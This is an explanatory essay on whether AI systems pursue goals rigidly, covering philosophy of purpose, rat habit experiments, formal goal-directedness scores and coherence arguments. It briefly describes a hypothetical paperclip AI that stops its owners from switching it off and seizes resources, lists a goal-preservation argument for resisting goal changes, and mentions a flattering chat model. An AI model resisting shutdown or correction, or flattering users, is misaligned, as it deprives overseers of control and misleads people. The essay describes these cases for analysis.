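# Do AI systems always pursue their goals? Goal-directed behaviour and rigid goal-seeking

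## What it means for a system to pursue a goal

Goal-directed behaviour is behaviour that tends to bring about a certain outcome and that adjusts when circumstances change. A swallow flying south, a homing torpedo and a person hunting for a lost key all show it. Philosophers, biologists and engineers have disagreed since the middle of the twentieth century about what such cases have in common. The question matters for artificial intelligence (AI) because many predictions about very capable AI systems are based on the assumption that they will pursue goals, and do so relentlessly.

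The assumption is familiar from a thought experiment in which a company tells an AI to make paperclips. The AI is far more capable than the people who built it, and it uses everything within reach to make them. It buys up the world's steel, prevents its owners from switching it off and takes apart machinery that people need because it contains metal. This behaviour is called rigid goal-seeking, which means pursuing one goal at every opportunity, with all available means, without ever revising or dropping it.

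The story runs together four claims about a system:

- It has a goal at all, as opposed to a set of reflexes or habits that happen to produce a certain result.
- It uses every means it has to reach the goal.
- It pursues the goal consistently, in unfamiliar situations as well as familiar ones.
- It never gives the goal up.

A system must have a goal to use every means to reach it, or to cling to it, so the first claim has to be true if any of the others is. Otherwise, one claim can be true without the others. Someone who wants to be rich but will not commit fraud has a goal but does not use every means to reach it. A clerk may guard the company's money at the office but waste it on business trips. A child may spend every hour of a summer building a raft and forget about it in September. *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues, 2025) defines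 goal-directedness only by the use of means, as a "propensity to use available resources and capabilities to achieve a given goal". Goal-directedness in this sense comes in degrees, and Everitt and colleagues point out that many ethical principles depend on its being partial, since they forbid some ways of reaching even a good end.

### Persistence and plasticity

The modern discussion of goal-directed machines goes back to *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology*, in which Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow (1943) sought an account of purpose that would fit both animals and machines. They called behaviour purposeful if an observer may interpret it as directed to a final condition, in which the behaving object stands in a definite relation to some other object or event. A clock's behaviour is not purposeful in this sense because, although its maker had a purpose, there is no final state toward which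 the hands move. The behaviour of a torpedo with a target-seeking mechanism is purposeful. They explained the torpedo's success by negative feedback, in which signals from the target correct its course according to how far off it is. If each correction overshoots, however, the swings grow wider and the machine misses.

In the 1970s, the philosopher Ernest Nagel identified two marks of goal-directed behaviour, both taken from this tradition. The first is persistence, which means that when something pushes the system off course, it compensates and continues toward the same end. The second is plasticity, the capacity to reach the same end by different routes or from different starting points. Bedau's *Goal-directed systems and the good* sets out Nagel's example in detail. The water content of mammalian blood stays close to 90 per cent. After a long drink, the kidneys remove water from the blood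 faster. After heavy sweating, they remove it more slowly, and the muscles release more water into the blood.

Persistence and plasticity both come in degrees. Lee and McShea (2020), in *Operationalizing Goal Directedness*, devised a way to measure them and tried it on bacteria swimming toward an attractive chemical and on a person following a heat gradient. They measure persistence as how much more likely than chance an entity is to move toward the goal after a disturbance. They measure plasticity by comparing the length of the entity's path with that of a straight path to the goal. This is narrower than Nagel's idea of plasticity because it considers only different starting points. The two measures were partly independent, so a system can be good at recovering from disturbances but poor at finding its way from a distance. The same system can also be more goal-directed in one setting than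 in another.

A well-known difficulty is that a marble in a bowl is both persistent and plastic, since it rolls back to the bottom whichever side it is pushed from, yet hardly anyone wants to say it has a goal. Nagel tried to exclude such cases by requiring that several independent variables govern the system. Bedau answers with a series of pendulums, which still have no goal when independent variables or forces are added. In one, the weight hangs on a rubber band whose length changes with the temperature, so two independent variables govern its swing. In another, the weight is steel and has a magnet underneath, so two independent forces pull it back to rest.

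The opposite error is possible too. Okasha (2022), in *Goal Attributions in Biology*, mentions a salmon whose home stream has dried up. The fish is still heading for the stream, although it will never arrive and no signal from the stream can guide it. Such cases have led some philosophers to look inside the system. Andrew Woodfield, also writing in the 1970s, held that the core of the concept is wanting something, and that we extend it to processes whose inner causes are sufficiently like wants. Nagel objected that nothing in a tadpole resembles a desire to become a frog. Okasha suggests that goal-directed processes, if they have anything in common, may share an inner state that represents the end and helps to produce the behaviour. Philosophers have not settled what a goal is, but persistence and plasticity remain useful evidence because we can observe them without looking inside the system.

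### A thermostat, a wasp and an abandoned errand

Lee and McShea count a house with a thermostat as goal-directed with respect to its temperature. If someone opens a window in January, the heating comes on. However, the thermostat has very little plasticity. It can only switch the heating or cooling on and off, and if the boiler breaks, it keeps sending the same useless signal. Nobody worries about the thermostat because it can do so little, but within its tiny range it fits the description of rigid goal-seeking rather well. It uses the only means it has, does so in the same way every day, and keeps to the set temperature until someone turns the dial.

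The usual example of a rigid animal is the digger wasp *Sphex*, which stocks her burrow with paralysed crickets. In the engineer Dean Wooldridge's account, quoted in Philosophy Now's *Wasps on Autopilot*, the wasp leaves the cricket at the entrance, inspects the burrow, then comes out and drags the cricket inside. If someone moves the cricket a few inches during the inspection, she brings it back to the entrance and inspects the burrow again. Wooldridge reported that on one occasion this happened forty times. The wasp has persistence of a sort, since she makes up for the disturbance. But she lacks plasticity, because she does not drag the cricket straight in, even though that would serve the same end.

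Real wasps do not normally repeat the routine endlessly. Keijzer (2013), in *The Sphex story*, traced the anecdote to an observation the French entomologist Jean-Henri Fabre published in 1879, and followed the later experiments up to 1985, which gave equivocal results throughout. The anecdote still clearly illustrates a routine that looks intelligent until someone interferes with it, but it is weak evidence about insects. Okasha describes a better example in *Portia* spiders, which make long detours around obstacles to reach their prey and seem to plan them. Experiments showed that the spider follows a simple rule about horizontal lines in its field of view, so its plastic behaviour comes from a mechanism that contains no plan.

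Suppose a woman sets out to buy a lamp. When she finds the road closed, she takes another street, and when the shop has sold out, she tries the next one. Then she learns that a friend is seriously ill and drives to the hospital instead. Until then she was as persistent and plastic as any torpedo. She then stopped pursuing the lamp, but it would be odd to conclude that she had never wanted it. Okasha remarks that when an attempt fails, people sometimes look for another way and sometimes change their goal or give up entirely. Barandiaran and Rama go further in *Sensorimotor teleology and goal directedness*, listing "coherent abandonment" beside success as a way in which goal-directed behaviour can properly end.

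### How psychologists separate goals from habits

A hungry rat in a box presses a lever and gets food. It may keep pressing because it has learned that pressing brings food and it wants the food. Or the food may have strengthened a link between the surroundings and the movement, so that being in the box is enough to trigger pressing. Psychologists call the first kind of behaviour goal-directed action and the second habit. Both explanations predict the same behaviour as long as the rat still wants the food.

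Outcome devaluation distinguishes between the predictions by making a reward worthless to an animal and then testing whether the animal still works for it. In the classic experiment, reported in *Instrumental Responding following Reinforcer Devaluation* (Adams and Dickinson, 1981), hungry rats learned to press a lever for one type of food and received another type whether they pressed or not. The foods were sugar pellets and grain pellets, according to *A theory of actions and habits in free-operant behavior* (Perez and Dickinson, 2019). The experimenters then took the lever away and made the rats ill after eating one of the two types, until they refused it. This was the food earned by pressing for the experimental group and the free food for the control group.

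Finally the lever came back, but pressing it no longer produced anything. If pellets had still arrived, a rat could have discovered during the test that the lever now led to something nasty, and learned to leave it alone. Without pellets, it could rely only on its earlier knowledge that pressing used to bring this food and that this food was now repulsive. The control group had also been ill and lost its taste for a food, so neither could explain a difference between the groups. In both of Adams and Dickinson's experiments, the rats with an aversion to the earned food pressed less. Later tests confirmed that the aversions were about equally strong in the two groups.

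Not all lever-pressing is like this. *Choice and goal-directed behavior in preschool children* (Klossek, Yu and Dickinson, 2011) summarises a follow-up by Adams in which some rats made 100 rewarded presses before the devaluation and others made 500. The first group then pressed less for the devalued food, but the second pressed just as much as rats whose food was still good. Throughout training, the two groups' behaviour had looked the same to an observer.

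Practice alone does not determine whether behaviour becomes a habit. *Context, attention, and the switch between habit and goal-direction in behavior* (Bouton, 2021) reports that rats still passed the test after about 1,054 rewarded presses when a tone signalled that food was available but only half of the tones led to any. When every tone brought food, pressing became a habit. Klossek and colleagues found a similar split in three- and four-year-olds who touched pictures on a screen to see cartoons. After the researchers had repeatedly shown them one cartoon, children who had learned with both pictures in view favoured the picture that led to the other cartoon, but children who had learned with one picture at a time did not. Habits can also become goal-directed again after a change of surroundings or an unexpected reward, according to Bouton.

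The test has weak points, especially with people. de Wit, Kindt and colleagues (2018), in *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits*, report five failed attempts to produce habits in people in the laboratory, in contrast to the many successes with rats. Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues (2026), in *The evaluation of devaluation*, warn that if the procedure fails to make the reward worthless, people may keep working for it because they still want it, and the experimenter will wrongly record a habit.

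Under this test, stopping counts as evidence of a goal, and carrying on regardless counts against one. A rat that stops has not necessarily given up everything it was after. Pressing for pellets was an instrumental goal, sought only because it helps to reach something else. The rat's final goal, sought for its own sake, may have been a decent meal, and nothing in the experiment took that goal away.

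### Policies, rewards and utilities

AI researchers describe a system's behaviour by its policy, the learned or programmed rule that determines what the system does given what it observes. A policy is often written π(a | x), the probability of taking action a given the input x. A reward is a number that a training process uses to strengthen or weaken behaviour, and the trained system need not seek it. Food had strengthened lever-pressing in Adams's heavily trained rats, but they kept pressing after they stopped wanting the food.

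A language model is a program trained on very large amounts of text to predict how a text continues. Further training, often with rewards, makes it useful for answering questions and carrying out instructions. A language-model agent is a language model that acts over many steps by using tools and reading the results. In experiments by Everitt and colleagues, for example, a model writes a command to measure a toy block, a simulated environment returns a somewhat inaccurate height, and the model reads it and chooses its next command.

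The remaining terms come from decision theory, the study of rational choice. A utility function gives each possible outcome a number, with higher numbers for outcomes that the agent ranks higher. The expected utility of an action is the average of these numbers, with each outcome weighted by its probability:

EU(action) = sum over outcomes of (probability of the outcome given the action × utility of the outcome)

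An expected-utility maximiser is an agent that always takes the action for which this sum is highest. Suppose such an agent must choose between two machines. The fast one has an 80 per cent chance of making 100 paperclips and a 20 per cent chance of breaking down and making none. The slow one is certain to make 70. If utility is the number of paperclips, the fast machine has an expected utility of 0.8 × 100 + 0.2 × 0 = 80 and the slow one 70, so the agent takes the fast machine. The choice can change if each further paperclip adds less utility than the one before. If utility is the square root of the number of paperclips, the fast machine has an expected utility of 0.8 × 10 = 8 and the slow one about 8.4, so the agent takes the slow machine.

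## How philosophers distinguish goals, preferences and dispositions

An expected-utility maximiser has a goal by definition, because its description includes a utility function. Real systems come with no such description, so people have to decide on other grounds whether they have goals. A chess program looks ahead through possible moves and plays the one that leads to the best positions, and hardly anyone objects to saying that it is trying to win. A chat model is a language model that developers have trained further, with rewards, to give answers that people rate highly. Many people would hesitate to say that it is trying to do anything, although it can write fluently about its aims and the chess program cannot. Philosophers disagree about both systems, partly because some look only at how a system behaves and others also ask how it came to behave that way.

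### Goals as a tool of prediction

The philosopher Daniel Dennett held that a system has beliefs and goals if treating it as a rational agent is a good way to predict what it will do. He called this treatment the intentional stance and contrasted it with two others. In the physical stance, we predict a system's behaviour from its material make-up and the laws of nature, and in the design stance, from what its makers built it to do. The design stance is enough to predict that an alarm clock will ring at the time we set, and adding that the clock wants to wake us would not improve the prediction.

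An opponent can predict a chess program's next move by assuming that it wants to win and will therefore take an undefended queen. Working out the move from the program's code is possible in principle, but would take far too long. Dung, in *Understanding Artificial Agency*, contrasts such a program with a pocket calculator. Saying that the calculator has the goal of giving correct answers would explain nothing, because there is no state that it keeps seeking or maintaining. If someone presses the wrong key, the calculator does not correct the mistake. Dung adds that goals in this sense are objective patterns in behaviour, which exist whether or not anyone takes the intentional stance.

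The chat model seems to pass Dennett's test too. *The Intentional Stance, LLMs Edition* points out that knowing about graphics cards and network layers hardly helps someone get useful answers from such a model. It is less clear which goal the model has. Dung suggests that accurate text prediction is the best goal to attribute to a language model before this further training. After the training, we might say that the model aims to help the user or to win the user's approval. Both descriptions predict the same answers in most conversations, and Dennett's test cannot distinguish between descriptions that predict equally well.

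### Goals as a product of learning

Fred Dretske, another philosopher, thought that good prediction was not enough. In his view, behaviour is action only if thought governs it, and this requires learning. Butlin (2022), in *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, explains the theory with a bird that learns to eat red pellets. The bird's visual system enters a certain state when red pellets are in view. Pecking in that state brings tasty food, so a connection forms between the state and the pecking. Dretske set three conditions for such behaviour to count as action:

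- An internal state of the system is correlated with some feature of the environment.
- The system learns to produce the behaviour when it is in that state.
- It learns this partly because of the correlation.

A thermostat fails the learning requirement because an engineer connected its internal state to the heating. The scarlet gilia, a plant whose flowers change colour at the height of summer, also fails. Dennett objected that it is unclear why the connection must come from learning rather than evolution or design. Butlin grants that the requirement needs a fuller defence, but he finds it unappealing to call thermostats and flowers agents.

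He himself objects that Dretske's conditions are too easy to meet. AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, learned to sort pictures into 1,000 categories. For each training picture, it assigned a probability to every category, and an algorithm then adjusted the network to make the correct label more likely. Some patterns inside the network came to correlate with pandas, and they cause the output "panda" because of that correlation. AlexNet therefore meets all three conditions, yet it does not seem to pursue anything.

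Butlin thinks that what AlexNet lacks is sensitivity to what its outputs bring about. It learned by supervised learning, in which the feedback gives the correct output for each input, and its answer to one picture had no effect on which picture came next. In reinforcement learning, by contrast, the system's actions affect the situations it meets later. The feedback is a reward, which does not reveal what the best action would have been. Butlin's example is DQN, a system that learned to play Atari video games from the pixels on the screen and the score. DQN estimates Q(s, a), the total future reward it can expect after taking action a in situation s. After each step, it moves the estimate in the direction of this error:

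R + γQ(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)

R is the reward the system has just received, γ is a discount on later rewards, and Q(s′, a′) is the estimated value of the best action in the new situation. Suppose opening a door earns no points but leads to a room with a treasure worth 100. At first, only the estimate for taking the treasure goes up. The next time the system opens the door, it reaches a room where the best action now has a high estimated value, so the estimate for opening the door goes up as well. If γ is 0.9, this estimate eventually approaches 90, and the system then opens the door because of what that leads to.

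Butlin concludes that an entity is an agent if and only if it has learned to respond selectively to its inputs by a process that is sensitive to instrumental value. The process must use information about how outputs change later inputs, and its function must be to promote some kind of feedback over a whole episode. On this view, whether an entity has a goal depends on how it learned to respond as it does.

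For Butlin, then, whether the chess program is an agent depends on how it came to play. It is an agent if it learned from rewards for winning games. If programmers supplied the rules and a formula for scoring positions, it is not an agent on his view, because it only plans with someone else's knowledge. He also excludes a program that learned by supervised learning to copy a reward-trained player, even if the copy makes the same move in every position. An opponent would predict all these programs' moves in the same way, so Dennett has no reason to treat them differently. Butlin's distinction helps explain why a program made a move, but it helps predict the next move only if the program's history affects how it responds to new positions.

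In Butlin's view, a language model that has learned only to predict text is not an agent, because its guesses during training never affected what text came next. *Instrumentality makes agents agenty* similarly distinguishes agents, which take intermediate steps that they do not value in themselves, from models that merely simulate text, for which "the action is the goal". According to the course slides *Do Language Agents Have Wellbeing?*, a 2024 paper by Butlin accepts chatbots further trained with rewards as agents, but with a reservation. Because this training rewards single answers, a model can learn to choose words for the sake of the whole answer, but not to choose an answer for the sake of what the user writes next. This reservation would apply less to a model rewarded for completing long tasks.

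Some AI researchers doubt that reinforcement learning makes such a difference. *Think carefully before calling RL policies "agents"* gives the example of a simulated robot that learns to do a backflip. Engineers use rewards because they cannot demonstrate the movements. If they could, and had the time, they could give the robot supervised feedback instead. Reward may therefore be only a way to provide feedback in more situations, in which case its use would be weak evidence that training produces an agent.

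### Five dimensions of agency

Dung avoids a single dividing line between agents and everything else. He describes agency along five dimensions, each a matter of degree:

- **Goal-directedness:** In its minimal form, this is what Dennett described. At a higher level, the system separately represents how good various outcomes are and which actions lead to them, and it uses both to choose. Such a system should pass the outcome-devaluation test.
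- **Autonomy:** The system starts acting without someone's prompting and relies on what it has learned more than on built-in knowledge.
- **Efficacy:** It affects the world without a human in between.
- **Planning:** It makes decisions that depend on one another over a long period.
- **Intentionality:** It acts for reasons, on which it can reflect.

A chess program that learned from rewards has goals in the minimal sense and some ability to plan, but it can affect only the game. A chat model that only produces text does nothing until someone writes to it, and it affects the world only through the person who reads its answers. If developers connect the same model to tools and let it run for hours, it scores higher on efficacy and needs less prompting once it has started. There may be no good answer to which system is more of an agent overall. The separate scores are more useful for judging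 danger, because a system that pursues a goal rigidly can do little harm if it has almost no efficacy.

Butlin (2023), in *Reinforcement learning and artificial agency*, argues that reinforcement learners may reasonably count as acting for a reason if they search ahead with a model of their environment. Dung replies that this is only the higher form of goal-directedness. He proposes that acting for a reason may also require the ability to recognise it as a reason and to endorse or reject it. A chess program can drop a plan when it finds a better move, but it cannot consider whether winning is worthwhile. On Dung's account, a system can therefore be very good at pursuing a goal without being able to question it.

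### Whether a chat model is stable enough to have desires

Goldstein and Levinstein, in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, find strong evidence that language models represent the world, but consider it an open question whether they also have the stable dispositions to act that desires require. Interpretationists such as Dennett attribute desires based on behaviour. Representationalists such as Dretske and Fodor also require internal states that represent things and play the right part in producing behaviour.

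Many interpretationists would accept the philosopher Robert Stalnaker's definition that a system desires an outcome if it tends to act in ways that would lead to that outcome if its beliefs were true. We therefore have to attribute beliefs and desires together. A chess player who moves her queen into danger may want to lose, or she may want to win and believe that the queen is safe.

The chess program easily meets Stalnaker's definition, since it makes very different moves in different positions and nearly all of them help it to win. The chat model is harder to judge because a small change in the wording of a question can greatly change its behaviour. Goldstein and Levinstein think this instability may be the most serious threat to the idea that language models have desires. If a model recommends one candidate for a job, then recommends another when the question is worded slightly differently,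 it is hard to say whom it wants the company to hire.

Goldstein and Levinstein consider two replies. The first is that every conversation creates a separate agent, so an instance playing chess has the goal of winning, while one writing poetry has no goals about chess. The second is that all the conversations serve one stable goal, such as pleasing the user, and different users call for different behaviour. The difference matters for rigid goal-seeking because a goal that belongs to one conversation ends with it, whereas a model with one underlying goal would pursue it in every conversation. They call for experiments that vary the prompt and check whether a model's plans stay the same.

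Some evidence suggests that AI systems make real plans. Goldstein and Levinstein cite experiments with the Ultimatum Game, in which one player proposes how to divide a sum of money and the other accepts or rejects the proposal. ChatGPT-3 tended to make more generous offers if it had previously played the responder, which suggests that it took the other player's position into account. Coding agents provide richer evidence because they break a task into parts, write and test the code, and try something else when a test fails.

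On the other side, users set these agents' goals, and each session begins without memory of the previous one. Several rounds of training and several layers of instructions also shape their behaviour, with no clear order of priority among them. This lack of a clear order seems the most damaging point. A locksmith also takes her goals from her customers, and a person who forgets each day's events can still want things during the day. But if an agent's apparent goals are a mix of competing tendencies, no single desire explains what it does.

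### Preferences, desires, intentions and habits

A preference ranks one option above another, but it need not lead to action. A man may prefer rain on Tuesday to rain on Wednesday and do nothing about it. Likewise, a model that ranks two options when asked may not act on the ranking, so researchers also study models' choices. A utility function expresses a preference in numbers, but Abel and Ho (2026) stress in *The syntax and semantics of goals* that the numbers have no meaning by themselves. Doubling every utility, or adding 10 to each, leaves the agent's preferences unchanged.

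Rewards cannot express every preference. Suppose a robot passes through two rooms in turn and must go left or right in each. Its owner is happy if it goes left in both or right in both, but dislikes any mixture. Let the rewards be L1 and R1 for going left or right in the first room, and L2 and R2 in the second. The two acceptable policies earn L1 + L2 and R1 + R2, and the two unacceptable ones earn L1 + R2 and R1 + L2. Together, the acceptable policies earn the same total as the unacceptable ones, so they cannot both earn more than both of the others. Abel and Ho report a general result of this kind for rewards that depend only on the current situation.

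A desire motivates, but another desire may outweigh it. Someone on a diet may want a slice of cake and not eat it. Abel and Ho therefore distinguish desires, which may not affect behaviour, from goals, which control it. People can also act without a desire behind the action, as in the philosopher Warren Quinn's example of a man who turns on every radio he finds switched off. The man does not want to hear anything and sees no value in what he does. Something in him drives the behaviour and uses his beliefs about where the radios are, but it seems wrong to call it a desire.

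According to *Do Language Agents Have Wellbeing?*, Butlin uses this case to argue that an agent can represent a goal without desiring it. For Butlin, a desire must play a part in practical reasoning, and the agent must acquire and revise its desires in ways that tend to make them fit together. In one experiment, language models controlled 25 characters in a virtual town, and one whose goal was to plan a Valentine's Day party invited others and coordinated the event. In *Language Agents Reduce the Risk of Existential Catastrophe*, Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini hold that such agents function as though they have beliefs and desires. Butlin accepts that the party planner is an agent but doubts that it desires the party, because the designers fixed its goals and it can reflect only on its memories. The paperclip machine is more like the man with the radios than like most people, whose desires normally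 restrain one another.

An intention goes further than a desire because it settles what to do, an idea the philosopher Michael Bratman developed in the 1980s. Suppose a woman would like to visit her sister on Saturday and would also like to stay at home and paint the kitchen. She can want both, but she cannot sensibly intend both. Once she has decided on the visit, she buys a ticket, turns down an invitation to lunch, and does not reconsider without a good reason. If her sister comes down with flu, she has a good reason, and she would be foolish to travel merely because she had decided to. Rigid goal-seeking is like sticking to an intention regardless of any new information.

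A habit persists regardless of its outcome. The heavily trained rats, for example, kept pressing a lever for food they no longer wanted. Goal-directed behaviour changes with new knowledge and can serve several goals at once. Abel and Ho describe a runner who wants to complete the Boston marathon without getting injured. She still goes on practice runs but lengthens them gradually, and if she learns that stretching helps prevent injuries, she starts to stretch.

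Habits and other ready-made behaviours do not combine so well. Abel and Ho imagine a rat that wants a big cheese straight ahead and a small blue cheese on one side, so it curves to that side on its way. If it wanted the big cheese and a small pink one on the other side, it would curve the other way. Averaging the two paths would send it straight ahead, past both small cheeses. A rat that wanted all three would detour to each small cheese on its way to the big one.

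This also explains why something can be disposed to produce a result without having the goal of producing it. A blender is disposed to produce apple purée when someone puts in apples and presses the button. *Ability to solve long horizon tasks correlates with wanting* points out that we would not normally say that the blender wants to blend apples. We might if it spat out oranges, crawled to the pantry, filled itself with apples and plugged itself in. A goal would explain why it did such different things in different circumstances, all with the same result, whereas the ordinary blender's disposition covers only one set of circumstances.

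Suppose a chat model flatters its users. It may be disposed to produce flattering phrases, or it may be flattering them to get their approval. A researcher could test this by having it talk to users who have made clear that they dislike flattery. If the model seeks approval and understands the situation, it should stop flattering them.

### A score for goal-directedness

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) turned Dennett's idea into a formal measure called maximum entropy goal-directedness. It measures how much better than chance we can predict a system's actions by assuming that it maximises a given utility function. The paper's example is a mouse that can tell whether a piece of cheese is to its left or right and moves towards it or away from it. The utility function gives 1 for getting the cheese and −1 for missing it.

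A perfect maximiser would always go to the cheese, so it would be a poor model of a mouse that sometimes makes mistakes. MacDermott and colleagues therefore consider every level of success that the mouse could achieve. For each level, they take the most random policy that achieves it, so that the prediction assumes nothing about the mouse beyond its goal and its competence. (Entropy is a measure of randomness.) In this example, these policies go to the cheese with probability

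e^β / (e^β + e^(−β))

The number β stands for the mouse's competence. At β = 0 the mouse moves at random, and as β grows it goes to the cheese more and more reliably. The score uses whichever of these policies best predicts what the mouse actually does:

score = average of [ln(probability that the best policy gives to the mouse's action) − ln(1 / number of options)]

Here ln is the natural logarithm. When there are several decisions, the score is the sum of the terms for all of them. If the mouse always goes to the cheese, the best policy gives this action a probability of 1, and the score is ln 1 − ln ½ = ln 2, or about 0.69. If the mouse goes to the cheese 80 per cent of the time, the best policy gives this action a probability of 0.8, with β = ln 2. The average logarithm of the policy's probabilities is then 0.8 × ln 0.8 + 0.2 × ln 0.2, or about −0.50, so the score is −0.50 + 0.69 = 0.19.

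| How often the mouse goes to the cheese | Score |
|---|---|
| 100% | 0.69 |
| 80% | 0.19 |
| 50% | 0 |
| 0% | 0.69 |

A mouse that always avoids the cheese also gets the highest score, because β can be negative. MacDermott and colleagues defend this result by arguing that the score shows how unlikely the mouse's performance is to be an accident. They add that anyone who dislikes the result can make the score negative when a system does worse than chance.

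Doubling all the utilities does not change the score, and the score is zero for any outcome the system cannot affect. Its maximum rises with the number of options and decisions, since a system with more choices has more opportunities to show its goals. With four options instead of two, a single decision can score up to ln 4, or about 1.39.

MacDermott and colleagues tested the measure on simulated agents that had to cross a small grid to reach a target without going over a cliff. When the researchers made an agent act at random more often, its score fell towards zero. When they enlarged the target, the score of a perfect agent also fell, because reaching an easy target is weaker evidence of trying to reach it. They also used an algorithm to search for the utility function that best fitted the perfect agent's behaviour. The score for this function stayed high even when the target was large,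 because the agent always went to the nearest part of the target and so behaved just like an agent whose goal was only that part.

The measure also does not reliably distinguish final goals from instrumental ones. MacDermott and colleagues prove that if a system can affect an outcome only through an intermediate state, it must score at least as high for the intermediate state as for the outcome. For example, if a mouse wants cheese and can reach it only through a door, it seems at least as keen on the door as on the cheese.

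Winning is a natural outcome to use when scoring a chess program, and few sequences of moves lead to it against a strong opponent. Choosing an outcome for the chat model is harder. MacDermott and colleagues warn that scoring a language model on the text it produces would tell us little, because any system that always responds in the same way gets the maximum score for its own actions if the class of utility functions is broad enough. A better choice would be something the text affects, such as whether a program the model has written passes its tests.

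### Whether goals are in the system or in the description

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, object that such a score measures how well a formal model fits the system rather than a property of the system, so a different model could produce a different score. In one of their examples, a mouse is on a grid with no cheese. Wandering at random is as good a strategy as any, so nobody can tell whether the mouse is looking for cheese. In another, a black hole swallows the mouse whichever way it goes.

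Such a mouse would score zero if the model represents its situation correctly, because its choices don't affect the outcome. MacDermott and colleagues can accept this result, since they treat the score as a measure of evidence and say that a system may have a goal that the evidence doesn't reveal. Rajcic and Søgaard have a stronger point about how finely we should describe a goal. A mouse that runs to the cheese may want that piece of cheese, any cheese or just an end to its hunger, and its run fits all three descriptions.

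They also point out that the measure treats everything around the system as background, although other agents may be reacting to the system. If one mouse sees a rival move away from the cheese, it has to work out whether the rival is bluffing or has a poor sense of smell. The rival may be asking the same about the first mouse, and the calculation soon becomes unmanageable. Rajcic and Søgaard recommend watching how goal-directed behaviour develops in realistic simulations with several agents, rather than giving up on measurement.

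Dennett's approach has a further weakness with unfamiliar minds. The intentional stance predicts well only if we already have a fair idea of what a system is likely to want. We have a fair idea for a chess program because people built it to play a game whose aim we know. Someone who had never heard of chess might assume that the program wanted to keep as many pieces as possible, and would be surprised by every sacrifice. We may be in a similar position with a very large neural network, because we understand how human goals lead to human behaviour but don't yet know whether this understanding carries over to the network. For the same reason, the score can be misleadingly low if the system is pursuing something that nobody thought to measure.

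One reply is to change the system's circumstances instead of only watching it. Suppose the cheese has always been under a lamp. A mouse that goes to the lamp and a mouse that goes to the cheese will get the same score for cheese until someone moves the lamp. MacDermott and colleagues suggest that such interventions may separate true goals, which predict behaviour well in changed conditions, from spurious ones, which happen to predict it in one setting. *Goal-Directed Behaviour and its Implications for Superintelligence* also proposes tests based on interventions, meant to distinguish the mere appearance of a goal from a mechanism that stores information about the goal and keeps it stable.

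We can also use interventions to partly answer Rajcic and Søgaard. We could investigate many of their questions about what the mouse really wants by experiment, such as by replacing the cheese with another kind, or feeding the mouse first and seeing whether it still runs. The results would be facts about the mouse, whichever formal model we preferred. More than one description might still fit them, since no one can test every alternative.

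Even careful experimenters can also misjudge an agent's goals from its behaviour. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues note that an agent may fail because it lacks the ability rather than the goal, and that an agent that does what we want may have a different objective. They therefore combine behavioural tests with evidence from inside the network. Rajcic and Søgaard warn, however, that different networks may realise the same goal in entirely different ways.

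## The case that capable AI will act as a consistent maximiser

It is possible to argue about what a very capable system would do with a goal without knowing which goal it has. The best-known arguments for expecting rigid goal-seeking from AI take this form. They come mainly from the computer scientist Steve Omohundro, the philosopher Nick Bostrom, the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky and people who have built on their work. There are four arguments, which support different parts of the claim:

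- **Coherence:** A system with inconsistent preferences wastes resources, so a capable system will not have them.
- **Goal preservation:** A system that changes its goal is less likely to achieve the goal it has now, so it has reason to prevent the change.
- **Selection:** Developers will build and train goal-directed systems because these are the most useful.
- **Competence:** Nothing can complete long and difficult tasks without steering steadily towards an outcome.

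### Coherence

In decision theory, preferences are coherent if they satisfy the axioms of expected utility. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern published the most famous set of axioms in 1944. They concern preferences among lotteries, which give various prizes with known probabilities. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) sets out four:

- **Completeness:** Given any two lotteries, the agent prefers one of them or finds them equally good.
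- **Transitivity:** If the agent finds A at least as good as B, and B at least as good as C, it finds A at least as good as C.
- **Continuity:** If the agent ranks B between A and C, there is some lottery between A and C that it finds exactly as good as B.
- **Independence:** If the agent finds A at least as good as B, this stays true when we mix the same chance of some third prize into both.

Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that an agent's preferences satisfy these axioms if and only if some utility function represents them, meaning that the agent always ranks lotteries by their expected utility. Suppose a traveller likes Cardiff best, then Bangkok, then Amsterdam, and finds a holiday in Bangkok exactly as good as a lottery with a 3/4 chance of Cardiff and a 1/4 chance of Amsterdam. If we give Cardiff a utility of 1 and Amsterdam 0, Bangkok must have a utility of 3/4 × 1 + 1/4 × 0 = 0.75.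 The theorem means only that she chooses as a maximiser with these utilities would, even if she has never thought of a number.

The theorem does not show why anyone should have such preferences, so defenders of the axioms use money pumps to argue that they should. Suppose an agent starts with A and prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, which violates transitivity. It will pay 1 for each swap to something it prefers.

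| Swap | Gives up | Receives | Total paid |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | A | C | 1 |
| Second | C | B | 2 |
| Third | B | A | 3 |

The agent has its original item again but is 3 poorer, although it preferred each new item to the one before. It can lose this way even if nobody is trying to exploit it. Omohundro (2009), in *AGI-08 Talk*, describes someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis, and so drives in circles, wasting time and energy.

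Yudkowsky's *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* (2017) sets a similar trap for people who violate independence. It uses a pattern of choices that the economist Maurice Allais described in the 1950s. Most people prefer $1 million for certain to a 90 per cent chance of $5 million. Most also prefer a 45 per cent chance of $5 million to a 50 per cent chance of $1 million. No utility function fits both preferences. If getting nothing has a utility of 0 and $1 million a utility of 1, the first preference requires

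0.9 × u($5 million) < 1

and the second requires 0.45 × u($5 million) > 0.5, which is the same as

0.9 × u($5 million) > 1

Suppose a man with these preferences will get nothing if a coin lands heads. If it lands tails, he will get whichever prize a switch selects, and the switch is set to the certain million. Before the toss, he pays a penny to move the switch to the riskier prize, because he prefers a 45 per cent chance of $5 million to a 50 per cent chance of $1 million. If the coin lands tails, he now prefers the certain million and pays another penny to move the switch back. However the coin lands, he would have done better to leave the switch alone.

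The same reasoning applies to agents that don't care about money. Yudkowsky imagines a hospital administrator who wants only to save as many lives as possible. If he spends $1 million on a transplant that saves one life and turns down a $100,000 machine that would save three, he could have saved more lives for less. Once he can't save more lives by reallocating money, his spending will be roughly consistent with a single price per life, even if he would be horrified to name one.

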